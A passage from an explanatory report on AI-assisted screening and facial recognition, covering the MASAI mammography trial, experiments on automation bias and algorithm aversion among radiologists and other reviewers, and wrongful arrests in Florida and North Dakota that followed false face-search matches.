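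The trial would show that AI support reduces interval cancers only if the whole confidence interval were below 1. The difference was 11 cancers, and if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large in about 41% of such trials. If the true reduction is about 12%, a trial would need roughly five times as many women to have a 50% chance of showing a reduction.

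Many reports nevertheless presented the reduction as established. AusDoc's headline was *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, and ecancer wrote that AI support "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%. Lund University's statement that there were 12% fewer interval cancers accurately describes the two groups, but it doesn't show that AI caused the difference. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, correctly describes the reduction as nonsignificant.

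The AI group had 27% fewer of the more aggressive interval cancers than the other group (43 versus 59). This is encouraging, but the same caution applies, because with so few cases the difference could be due to chance.

The higher sensitivity does not settle the question either. The researchers calculated it by dividing the cancers found at screening by the sum of those cancers and the interval cancers, which appear between screenings. With AI support, radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the other group did, its sensitivity would still have been 78%. Most of the gain came from finding more cancers at screening, not from a fall in interval cancers.

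Those additional cancers may have been found at the next screening or later anyway, in which case the women gained earlier treatment. Some may be cancers that would never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Hernström and colleagues' data favour the first explanation. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and there was no increase in the lowest-grade cancers that had not yet invaded the surrounding tissue. Results from later screening rounds would help show how many of the cancers had only been found early.

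The trial also took place in one country, with one AI system, one make of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists, as Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, pointed out in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026). The researchers did not record race or ethnicity, so the results cannot show whether the software works equally well for all racial and ethnic groups.

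Studies elsewhere found similar results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites a non-randomized German study of 463,094 women. Radiologists in that study found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without, while recalling about the same share of women. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in a Korean study where one radiologist read each scan, detection rose from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support.

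In ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist plus AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found about 2% fewer, which still counted as non-inferior. If software can match two radiologists at finding cancers, a screening programme cannot assume that adding a person improves detection. It would have to compare the software alone with the software plus a radiologist, counting both cancers found and false positives.

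## How a machine's suggestion changes the reviewer's judgement

Most people who check recognition systems know what the software concluded, unlike the Sydney passport officers in the previous section, who compared faces without that information. A police officer receives an alert that a passer-by is on the watchlist, and a radiologist sees a circle on a mammogram marking where to look. If such a suggestion changes what reviewers notice or decide, their errors are no longer independent of the machine's. The check then catches fewer errors than an organisation would expect from the reviewers' unaided accuracy.

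### Automation bias, justified reliance and distrust

Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than its reliability warrants, and it takes two forms. In an error of commission, the reviewer accepts a wrong report, as when an officer stops the wrong person because of a false match. In an error of omission, the reviewer misses something because the machine did not report it, as when a radiologist overlooks a tumour that the software left unmarked.

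A reviewer can accept a machine's wrong answer without being biased. Suppose a reviewer working alone judges 80 of 100 images correctly and the software judges 95 correctly. Always accepting the software's answer reduces the reviewer's errors from 20 to 5, which makes it sensible, at least if all errors are equally serious. But the reviewer would have judged about 4 of those 5 images correctly alone, so someone who looked only at them could mistake sensible reliance for bias. To demonstrate bias, an experiment has to compare reviewers' aided decisions with their unaided ones, or with the best use they could have made of the machine's output.

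The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, or rejecting a machine's output when it should be accepted. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, wrongly overrode it.

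The same reviewer may accept the machine's wrong answers on hard images and reject its right ones on images that only seem easy, so a low rate of one mistake does not imply a high rate of the other.

Researchers have proposed several ways a suggestion could mislead a reviewer. The machine's answer may act as an anchor, meaning that the reviewer starts from it and adjusts too little. The reviewer may search an image less thoroughly because the software has already searched it. The reviewer may also accept a wrong answer because accepting it usually takes less work than correcting it.

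### Anchoring on the machine's number

Anchoring is easiest to measure when the answer is a number. Before some genetic tests on a tumour, a pathologist estimates what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, usually by eye because counting takes too long. If a pathologist first estimates 40%, then sees the software's estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, they have moved half of the way. Psychologists call this fraction the weight of advice:

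weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to make such estimates for 20 images. The experts first judged the images unaided, then judged them again at least two weeks later with an estimate from software. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images. The software was a real system, accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on many of the others.

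The final estimates were close to a weighted average, with a weight of 0.55 on the participant's own earlier estimate and 0.44 on the software's. These weights do not in themselves show bias, because the best way to combine two equally accurate estimates with independent errors is to give each a weight of 0.5. The software also reduced participants' mean error, from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without a countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one.

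Participants also shifted their judgements towards the software's estimates when those estimates were wrong, which is the evidence for harmful anchoring. They gave bad estimates less weight than good ones, but did not disregard them.

Some of these shifts would have mattered to a patient. One kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an assessment as correct if it put the sample on the right side of that threshold. In 67 of the 560 assessments made with software, participants followed the software's suggestion from one side of the threshold to the other. Of these changes, 29 corrected an error and 38 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, even though the software reduced the average size of the errors.

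The reported automation bias rate of 7% comes from the 38 cases. It may overstate the software's effect, because people who estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart, will sometimes give answers on different sides of a cutoff even without software. A group that read the images twice without software would have shown how often this happens. The 7% is also a share of all assessments, including those where the software was right, so the share of wrong suggestions that misled participants must have been higher.

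Time pressure did not make these reversals more common (19 of 280 assessments both with and without the countdown), but it seemed to make them worse. The average error in these cases was 19 percentage points without a countdown and 28 with one. The weight reviewers gave the software's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48.

Participants with more years in the job relied on the software less. Those who had been confident when working alone also relied on it slightly less, but those who felt confident after seeing its estimate relied on it more. Average confidence rose from 3.3 to 3.6 on a five-point scale when the software was present. A reviewer's confidence in a match is therefore weaker evidence if they already knew the machine's answer, because that answer may have made them confident.

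### What radiologists look at

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested how software's marks on mammograms, or the lack of them, affect the people who read the images. The ten readers came from England's breast screening service and had a median of 14 years' experience. They examined 60 cases alone and, six weeks later, the same cases with software made by Lunit, which scored regions from 0 to 100 for suspicion and marked those that scored 10 or more. A camera tracked the readers' eyes.

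The researchers chose cases on which the software often failed. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and wrongly marked 14 of the 20 scans from women without cancer.

Of the 14 cancers that the software missed, the median reader found 71% (10 cancers) when working alone but only 39% (5 or 6) with the software. This is strong evidence of errors of omission, because the same people had found many of the same tumours six weeks earlier.

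The eye-tracking data only weakly support the idea that readers searched less. On the cancers that the software missed, readers paused to look at a spot 0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47 when they read without the software. Over a 25-second reading, the difference is less than one pause, yet the number of cancers found fell by almost half. The lost pauses may have been the ones that would have landed on the tumour. Or readers may have looked at the tumour and dismissed it because it had no mark, in which case the software changed their judgement more than their search. A record of whether each reader's eyes reached the tumours they missed could show which explanation is right, but an average number of pauses cannot.

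The same influence on attention can help when the software is right. At Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands, Jessie Gommers and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists as they read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. According to RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, the radiologists detected cancer more accurately with the software and spent more time looking at regions that contained a lesion. The researchers found no clear difference in average sensitivity, specificity or reading time. These results are compatible if accuracy measures how well a radiologist's level of suspicion separates women with cancer from those without, which can improve without clearly changing how many women the radiologist would recall.

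Gommers suggested that radiologists moved faster through normal scans because the software's low scores reassured them. This saves time when the scan is normal, but a low score may reassure radiologists in the same way when the software has missed a cancer.

### Why a missing mark can do more harm than a wrong one

Readers in Taib and colleagues' study recalled fewer healthy women when they used the software, even on the 14 scans that it had wrongly marked. If they had trusted every mark, they would have recalled more. Median specificity on these scans rose from 21% to 39%. A typical reader cleared 3 of the 14 women when working alone and 5 or 6 with the software.

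Part of the explanation may be that a mark can be easier to check than its absence. A reader can look at a wrongly marked spot and decide that it is harmless tissue, but can only discover a missing mark by searching the whole image as if the software were not there. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the researchers' conclusion that companies should set their software mainly to avoid false negatives, because readers may dismiss false positives. The researchers also cautioned that reading takes longer when there are more marks. Median reading time was 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more.

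But easy checking does not explain why specificity improved. It could make a wrong mark harmless, but it would not make readers better than they were without the mark. The scores may explain the improvement. In one example that AuntMinnie reproduces, the software marked a healthy woman's scan in three places, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something as suspicious when working alone, and only two did so with the software. A worried reader may have taken a score of 35 to mean that the mark was not very suspicious. If so, readers were following the software's advice about that scan rather than rejecting it.

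Alternatively, the readers may have become less willing to recall anybody in the second round. They would then have found fewer cancers and recalled fewer healthy women, which matches the results. All the readers worked alone in the first round and with software in the second, so the order of the rounds could have contributed. This explanation can be tested on the 26 cancers that the software marked correctly. If readers found at least as many of these in the second round as in the first, a general reluctance to recall would not explain the results.

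How much a wrong suggestion misleads reviewers may depend on their experience. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assign 40 mammograms to categories of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category in about 80% of cases when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

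The inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow suggestions that overstated the suspicion, an error of commission. So a hospital cannot assume its staff will dismiss false positives just because ten veterans did. But the drop for the most experienced group was also large, so experience only reduced the problem.

### The effort of correction

An interface can discourage corrections by making them more work. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 2,784 people recruited online. Participants saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves. Some participants only had to click "incorrect" to reject a figure, while others also had to enter the right one.

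People who had to enter the right figure rejected fewer suggestions, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures. The extra work acted like a higher threshold for disagreeing with the machine. Overall, these participants were right slightly more often, 68% of the time compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared when the researchers allowed for participants' characteristics.

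Whether reviewers should have to justify a decision depends on which error the review is supposed to catch. If a police force requires operators to explain in writing why they rejected a candidate match, but lets them confirm one with a click, confirming becomes easier than rejecting, even though it is the more dangerous decision. Requiring the explanation for confirmations instead would probably produce fewer false matches and more missed true matches.

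In this experiment, half of the participants could win a £0.75 bonus for accuracy if they finished in the top 10%, but they did no better than the rest. A larger bonus might have worked. It also made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, which suggests that people do not necessarily become more careful after a run of errors.

How easily people could verify the answer made a much larger difference. Participants caught 82% of errors when the AI's figure contained a typo, such as swapped digits, and about 77% when it came from the wrong year or category in the table. They caught only 31% when recognizing the error required understanding the rules for counting emissions. These participants had the whole table in front of them, but many could not use it to identify the error.

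### Following bad advice about faces

Pearson, Dror and colleagues, in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026), used a task closer to police work. They showed 295 people 80 photographs, half of real faces and half of computer-generated ones, and asked which were real. Each photograph came with guidance, which was right for exactly half of the set. The researchers told some participants that the guidance came from an AI and others that it came from people.

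With AI guidance, participants agreed on average with 30.5 of the 40 correct suggestions and 17.9 of the 40 wrong ones. Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used the guidance strategically, relying on it more when it was right.

Participants would have agreed more often with correct guidance even if they had ignored it, because people could often see for themselves whether a face was real. In earlier tests without guidance, people judged such faces correctly 67% of the time. At that rate, participants who ignored the guidance would have agreed with about 27 of the correct suggestions and 13 of the wrong ones. Participants actually agreed with about 4 more of the correct suggestions and 5 more of the wrong ones, so bad guidance seems to have swayed them about as much as good guidance did.

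| | Share of faces judged correctly |
|---|---|
| No guidance (earlier tests) | 67% |
| Correct AI guidance | 76% |
| Wrong AI guidance | 55% |

Because the guidance was right as often as wrong, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out, and overall accuracy with AI guidance was 66%. Someone who saw only this average might conclude that the guidance had no influence. The earlier tests involved different participants, so the table shows only approximately how much the guidance changed people's judgements.

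Human guidance had almost the same effect as AI guidance. Participants agreed with 30.2 of the correct human suggestions and 16.7 of the wrong ones, and the difference from AI guidance could easily be due to chance. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general willingness to take advice. A second officer who knows that a colleague has already confirmed a match could be swayed in the same way as one who sees a match suggested by a computer.

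Among people with AI guidance, those who viewed AI more favourably were worse at telling real faces from generated ones. Similarly, Beck and colleagues found that participants who had expressed more scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier caught more of its errors, although they also rejected more correct figures. Neither study randomly assigned people's attitudes, so something else about the sceptics may explain their better performance.

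The order of a candidate list can also work as a suggestion. Pearson and colleagues cite research on fingerprint searches in which examiners were more likely to declare a false match with a print near the top of the list and to miss a true match further down. The order showed which print the software ranked highest, even though the list did not label any print as the answer.

### People who overrode the machine well

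Automation bias is not inevitable. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (2022), Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers asked 132 people to sort 256 distorted photographs of everyday things, such as dogs, chairs and trucks, into 16 categories. Each participant had help from one of three classifiers on 192 of the images and worked alone on the other 64. One classifier was less accurate than people, one was about as accurate, and one was more accurate.

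Participants did better with a classifier's help than without it, even with the classifier that was worse than people, so they must have taken its advice mainly when it was useful. Their accuracy came close to a theoretical maximum, which counts an image as correct if either the person working alone or the classifier got it right.

Tejeda Lemus and colleagues conclude that there was no automation bias, but their direct test for it was lenient. They compared participants with someone who accepts every answer from the classifier, so a person who deferred too often, but not always, would pass. Better evidence for their conclusion is that participants came close to the theoretical maximum, since people who often accepted wrong answers they could have corrected would have fallen well short of it.

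The researchers give three reasons for the good result. People are experts at recognizing everyday objects, and they know when they are unsure. Participants had to state their confidence in every answer, which may have made them think harder. They also saw the correct answer after each image, so they could learn when to trust the classifier. The display also showed the classifier's uncertainty by faintly shading several categories when none was clearly the most likely.

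In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 US Army cadets at West Point, who may one day make such decisions in war. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile by comparing the shapes of its wings and tail with a guide. They then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answers. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

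In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were about 8% and 18%.

The cadets also responded more than the public did to information about the adviser's quality. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told that the adviser had been tested extensively, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. The public changed their answers at almost the same rate either way. Neither group distinguished much between AI and human advisers.

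It is less clear whether military training caused the difference between the groups. In practice trials, cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, barely better than guessing between two options, so the public had good reason to take advice. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice trials measure ability only roughly. The researchers had also tested the public in 2022, before AI chatbots became widely familiar. They acknowledge that they cannot prove the cadets' training was the cause.

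Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and treat this as algorithm aversion. That figure probably overstates distrust. The analysis was meant to cover only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, but it includes 1,592 trials from the public, about as many as all the easier trials with AI advice (702 people × 5 trials × 45% ≈ 1,580). It therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the first answer. A participant who was right and kept their answer after the AI agreed would then count as having rejected correct advice.

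The experiment tested only errors of commission. Participants always received advice, so nobody could overlook an aircraft because the system had failed to flag it. The cadets' good results therefore don't show how well they would avoid errors of omission, the kind that hurt the radiologists most.

### Radiologists who made too little of good predictions

The largest experiment with professional image readers found that they gave too little weight to the AI's suggestions. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 patients. The radiologists read some X-rays with no other information and others with the patient's clinical history, an AI's estimate of the probability of each condition, or both. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest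 specialists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history did improve their accuracy, so they had useful information that the AI lacked.

Gains in some cases and losses in others cancelled out in the average. AI predictions improved radiologists' judgements when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and worsened them when the AI was uncertain. The predictions also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but worsened the judgements of those who had been confident that the patient did not have the condition.

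Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine two pieces of evidence:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

Somebody who combines the evidence correctly gives a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence (b) and their own (d). The researchers define automation bias as b greater than d, and its opposite, automation neglect, as b less than d. In the model that best fitted the radiologists, d was close to 1 and b was lower, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight relative to their own.

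The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both rest largely on the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the odds of disease at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. The AI then gives a prediction that, taken alone, would multiply the odds by 4. If the AI had independent evidence, the correct odds would be 1 to 1, a probability of 50%. But if it has only detected the same shadow, its prediction adds no information, and the probability should stay at 20%.

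A radiologist who gives the AI half of its proper weight (b = 0.5) multiplies the odds by 2 instead of 4 and gets a probability of 33%. That is too low if the AI's evidence is new, and too high if the radiologist has already counted it. So people can underuse a machine in general and still let it mislead them in particular cases. Telling reviewers to trust the machine more, or less, would correct one of these mistakes and worsen the other.

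The result may not apply to every system. The radiologists saw probabilities instead of marks on the image, and the algorithm dates from 2019. They also had not worked with it for long, although the researchers had explained its performance and shown them 50 examples. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction, unless radiologists learn to combine the evidence better.

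### What separates the good results from the bad

No experiment varied all the likely causes at once, so any explanation of the differences is partly guesswork. Skill at the specific task seems to matter more than professional status. Nearly everybody can recognize a dog in a distorted photograph, and the people who did that task used the classifier well. Taib and colleagues' readers were experienced professionals, but finding a subtle cancer is hard even for them. The results for birds and fake hotel reviews in the previous section also fit this explanation.

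Feedback could also explain part of the difference. Participants in Tejeda Lemus and colleagues' experiment learned the right answer within seconds, 256 times. A radiologist who misses a cancer may not hear about it for a year or more, if at all, and a police operator may never learn that the right suspect was seventh on the list. But the experiment had no comparison group without feedback, so feedback alone can't be treated as the explanation.

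How easily reviewers can check a suggestion probably explains more. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study all did the same kind of task, yet they caught 82% of one type of error and 31% of another. A gun in an X-ray of a bag may be obvious once a box appears around it, but two photographs of similar-looking strangers can stay ambiguous however long someone looks at them.

The type of error also matters. The experiments on everyday images and aircraft gave people a definite answer to accept or reject. In the mammogram experiments, the software could also fail by marking nothing, and this failure produced the largest loss among experienced readers in Taib and colleagues' study.

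### Why these experiments do not give the rate of harm in practice

The fall in radiologists' sensitivity from 71% to 39% applies only to cancers that the software missed, not to all cancers. The software missed 35% of the cancers in the test, a share that resulted from how the researchers chose them. If software misses a smaller share in practice, this loss would affect fewer patients, and more may benefit from a correct mark.

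The effect on sensitivity across all cancers is:

change = (share marked × gain on marked cancers) − (share missed × loss on missed cancers)

The table shows how large the gain on the cancers the software catches must be to offset an assumed loss of 32 percentage points on each cancer it misses.

| Cancers missed by the software | Loss across all cancers (points) | Gain needed on marked cancers (points) |
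|---|---|---|
| 35%, as in the test | 11.2 | 17.2 |
| 20% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 5% | 1.6 | 1.7 |

With software that misses 5% of cancers, even a small improvement in detecting the rest would outweigh the harm from those misses. The errors that Taib and colleagues measured are therefore compatible with the higher sensitivity of the AI group in the Swedish MASAI trial. Researchers still have good reason to include many machine errors in a test, because these errors are rare in ordinary screening. If software misses one cancer in ten and a screening programme finds about six cancers per 1,000 women, researchers would need some 23,000 scans to collect 14 misses.

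The loss on each missed cancer could also differ in practice. Two-thirds of the women in the test had cancer, and readers who keep finding cancers may search harder than those who see one every few hundred scans. Readers in a test also know that their decisions will not affect a patient, which may make them more careless or more willing to recall women.

An error could be more dangerous when it comes from a very accurate machine. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The readers in the mammography test had little experience with such software, so they had not had years to get used to it being right. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes an editorial by the radiologist Paola Clauser, who warns that even experienced colleagues used to good performance might overlook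 a change after a software update. The machine would then make more errors while reviewers trusted it as much as before.

An overall improvement can also hide harm to particular patients. If software helps radiologists find 30 additional cancers but leads them to overlook 10 they would have found alone, a trial records a gain of 20. To count the 10, a hospital would need radiologists to read a sample of scans both with and without the software and check which cancers they found only without it.

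## How one false match passes through several checks

After a face search, several people usually have a chance to notice a false match before police make an arrest. An analyst looks at the candidates, a detective compares the photographs, a witness views a line-up, and a prosecutor and a judge read the application for a warrant. If each of the five caught half of the false matches that reached them, and their errors were independent, only one false match in 32 would lead to an arrest. But in the wrongful arrests that have become public, most of these people were judging whether the suspect looked like the culprit, and a face search selects people who do.

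### Why a lookalike passes one check after another

When the top candidate is an innocent lookalike, a detective who compares the two photographs will see the resemblance, and so will a witness.

A photo line-up shows the suspect among several "fillers", people the police know to be innocent, so that a witness who guesses will probably pick a filler. The ACLU's complaint on behalf of Robert Dillon explains why this is weak protection against mistaken witnesses after a face search. If the search returns an innocent person because he looks like the culprit, officers then choose fillers who look like him, not like the culprit. He is therefore probably the closest of the six people shown to the face the witness remembers, and even a witness with a good memory may pick him.

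Suppose, with invented figures, that a witness picks the culprit 60% of the time when he is in the line-up. An innocent suspect gets picked 10% of the time if police found him through, say, a tip about his car, but 40% of the time if a face search found him because he looks like the culprit. A pick therefore multiplies the odds of guilt by 6 (60 ÷ 10) for a suspect found through the tip, but only by 1.5 (60 ÷ 40) for one found through the face search. If the odds of guilt were even before the line-up, the pick should raise the probability of guilt to 86% in the first case and 60% in the second.

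The table adds a detective's comparison and a second witness, again with invented figures.

| Check | Accepts the culprit | Accepts an unrelated innocent person | Accepts a lookalike | Odds multiplied by, against an unrelated person | Odds multiplied by, against a lookalike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective compares photographs | 90% | 10% | 60% | 9 | 1.5 |
| First witness | 60% | 10% | 40% | 6 | 1.5 |
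| Second witness | 60% | 10% | 40% | 6 | 1.5 |
| All three | 32.4% | 0.1% | 9.6% | 324 | 3.4 |

If the candidate from the search had a 20% chance of being the culprit, the three checks together raise that chance to 46%. Police who treated the checks as unrelated to the search would multiply the odds by 324 and put the chance at 99%.

Even 46% may be too high. The calculation assumes that when the suspect is a lookalike, the detective and the witnesses err independently. But some lookalikes resemble the culprit more than others, and one who fools the detective will probably fool a witness more than 40% of the time. If the second witness always chose the same person as the first, the second pick would add no evidence.

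Evidence that has nothing to do with the suspect's face can be much stronger, because looking like the culprit does not affect, for example, where a person shops. Suppose that bank records would place 90% of innocent suspects from another state at home on the day of the crime, but only 1% of culprits, whose cards someone else had used. Such a record divides the odds of guilt by 90, which lowers the probability of guilt from 46% to less than 1%.

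How often real witnesses pick lookalikes is harder to establish. According to the ACLU's complaint, a witness picked the wrongly matched person in more than half of the 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed false matches. But police are less likely to arrest someone when the witness picks nobody, so those line-ups rarely enter such a list. The cases show that witnesses make this mistake, but they don't establish that it happens 40% of the time. To measure the rate, researchers could stage a crime and compare line-ups built around search results with line-ups built around other innocent suspects.

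In one of these cases, a face search wrongly identified Robert Williams in Detroit, and a detective then showed a line-up to a security consultant for the shop where the theft had happened. According to the ACLU's complaint on Williams's behalf, the consultant had not been in the shop that day and had only watched the surveillance video, which the police already had. Picking Williams could therefore show only that he resembled the man in the video, and the software had already returned him because of that resemblance.

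### Robert Dillon and the regular customer

Dillon's complaint gives only his side, but it is the most detailed public account of how a false match passes from one person to the next.

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. The next day an officer used his phone to photograph a computer screen showing the surveillance footage. The man's face in these photographs was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The investigating officer sent images from the footage to nearby police agencies, and a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a face search and replied that the images were a 93% match to Dillon.

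| Who checked | What they saw | What else could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Sheriff's sergeant | Poor images from the footage, and the search results | The original video; a second analyst's opinion |
| Investigating officer | The footage, Dillon's police photograph and the "93% match" | The other candidates and their scores; the restaurant's order records; footage of the customer's earlier visits |
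| Restaurant manager | Six photographs, more than two months after the incident | Nothing beyond her own memory |
| Prosecutors and judge | The officer's written account | Dillon's denial, his address and the number plate search, all missing from the application |

The officer phoned Dillon on the day he received the match. Dillon said that he lived in Fort Myers, had never been to Jacksonville Beach, and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. The officer replied that he had looked at the footage and was convinced it showed Dillon. According to the complaint, the officer did not compare the scar with the footage or record the call in the case file.

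The manager said she was "100%" sure of her choice of photograph, but she had been busy during the incident and knew the man mainly as a regular customer. If he was a regular, she had almost certainly chosen the wrong photograph, because Dillon lived hundreds of miles away. The warrant application included her choice but not her description of the man as a regular. The girl had spoken to the man, but nobody showed her any photographs.

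Two checks did not depend on Dillon's face. The local police had no record of any contact with him, and number-plate cameras had not recorded either of his vehicles in the county on the day of the incident or the day before or after. Neither result proved his innocence, since he could have come in another car or along roads without cameras, but both were in his favour, and they were the only new kinds of evidence the investigation had produced.

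Sergeant Walters's identification and the manager's both rested on Dillon's resemblance to the man in the restaurant, and the manager would never have seen Dillon's photograph without the facial recognition search. Yet the application to the judge stated that the manager had picked "the same subject identified by Sergeant Walters using facial recognition technology", which a reader would naturally take as two separate identifications.

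A sheriff's deputy arrested Dillon in August 2024, eight months after the phone call, and prosecutors dropped the charges about two months later. By then he had sent them text messages indicating that he had spent the day of the incident at work as usual, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. The police could have asked for the same evidence when they first spoke to him.

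Each agency put the responsibility on somebody else. The Jacksonville Beach police said that they submit all warrant requests to the State Attorney's Office, which alone decides whether to proceed. Prosecutors, however, depend heavily on what the police tell them. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, said that he would probably kick an officer out of his office for offering a face recognition hit as grounds for an arrest. The sheriff's office in Pinellas County, which runs the search system, said that its results "are never 'matches'" and that it was wrong to arrest someone solely because of one.

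But the officer also had the manager's choice, so he did not rely solely on the search. Under his department's policy, officers were supposed to act on the agency's "own identity determination" and not only on search results. The ACLU argues that an officer could reasonably think a line-up satisfied this policy. A ban on relying on a face search alone does little if officers can satisfy it with evidence derived from that search.

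### Jalil Richardson and two witnesses

The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office made another wrongful arrest in a case with a better witness. According to Action News Jax, a man reported in April 2025 that he had unknowingly bought a stolen car from someone he had met in a supermarket car park. An officer ran a face search using surveillance footage, and the software returned Jalil Richardson as an 85% match. The buyer then picked Richardson from a line-up. Officers also showed a line-up to the buyer's brother.

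According to Action News Jax, the State Attorney's Office said that the match and two eyewitness identifications had been enough to establish probable cause, the standard for an arrest. In the invented example, two eyewitness identifications multiply the odds of guilt by 36 if the suspect was found in some other way, but by at most 2.25 if he was found because he resembles the culprit. Treating the match and both identifications as if they were independent therefore counts much of the same evidence three times.

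Richardson lived in Charlotte, North Carolina, 400 miles away. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* reports that his time cards showed he was at work when the culprit was selling the car. Richardson told reporters that nobody had contacted him or checked whether he had been in Florida. He spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and 53 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges, and he says he lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

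The sheriff's office replied that face recognition is "just one tool in a large toolbox" and that it would be wrong to assume it decided Richardson's arrest. The officers may have given more weight to the witnesses than to the software. But the face recognition search put Richardson in the line-up, and Reason found no investigative step other than the line-ups. Calling his employer would have tested the match with evidence that didn't depend on his face.

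### Angela Lipps and the photograph on a false document

In the spring of 2025 a woman used false identity documents to steal money from banks in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph from one of the documents through Clearview AI's software. It returned a social media photograph of Angela Lipps, who lived in Tennessee, according to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*.

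Fargo's detectives received Lipps's name and wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched for the surveillance photographs from the banks. In MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, points out that the photograph on a false document may not show the person using it. Even a perfect match to that photograph would not have shown that Lipps was in the bank.

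A Fargo detective made his own comparison and, according to PPC Land, wrote in court documents that Lipps appeared to match the suspect in facial features, body type and hairstyle. Lipps disputes this in her lawsuit, alleging that her features and build differ from those of the woman in the footage and that she has a neck tattoo the woman lacks. According to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, her complaint also states that no witness at the banks identified her. On her account, then, the main check on the search result was a visual comparison by a detective who already knew whom the software had suggested.

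Prosecutors reviewed the case, a judge issued a warrant, and US Marshals arrested Lipps on 14 July 2025. Prairie Public's *Zibolski* (2026) gives the police's timeline of what followed:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 July | Officers arrest Lipps in Tennessee |
| 30 October | She arrives at the jail in Fargo's county |
| 5 December | Fargo police learn that she is there |
| 12 December | Her lawyer tells police about evidence that would clear her |
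| 19 December | Police interview her |
| 23 December | The detective, prosecutors and a judge agree to dismiss the charges |

Her bank records indicated that she was in Tennessee during the thefts. Police agreed to drop the charges 11 days after learning of this evidence, but she had already spent five months in custody. Gulf News notes that part of her time in the Tennessee jail was also for unrelated probation violations, so the face search may not explain all of it. Still, police did not learn that she had arrived in North Dakota until 36 days later. Zibolski later admitted that better communication with the jail could have resolved her case sooner.

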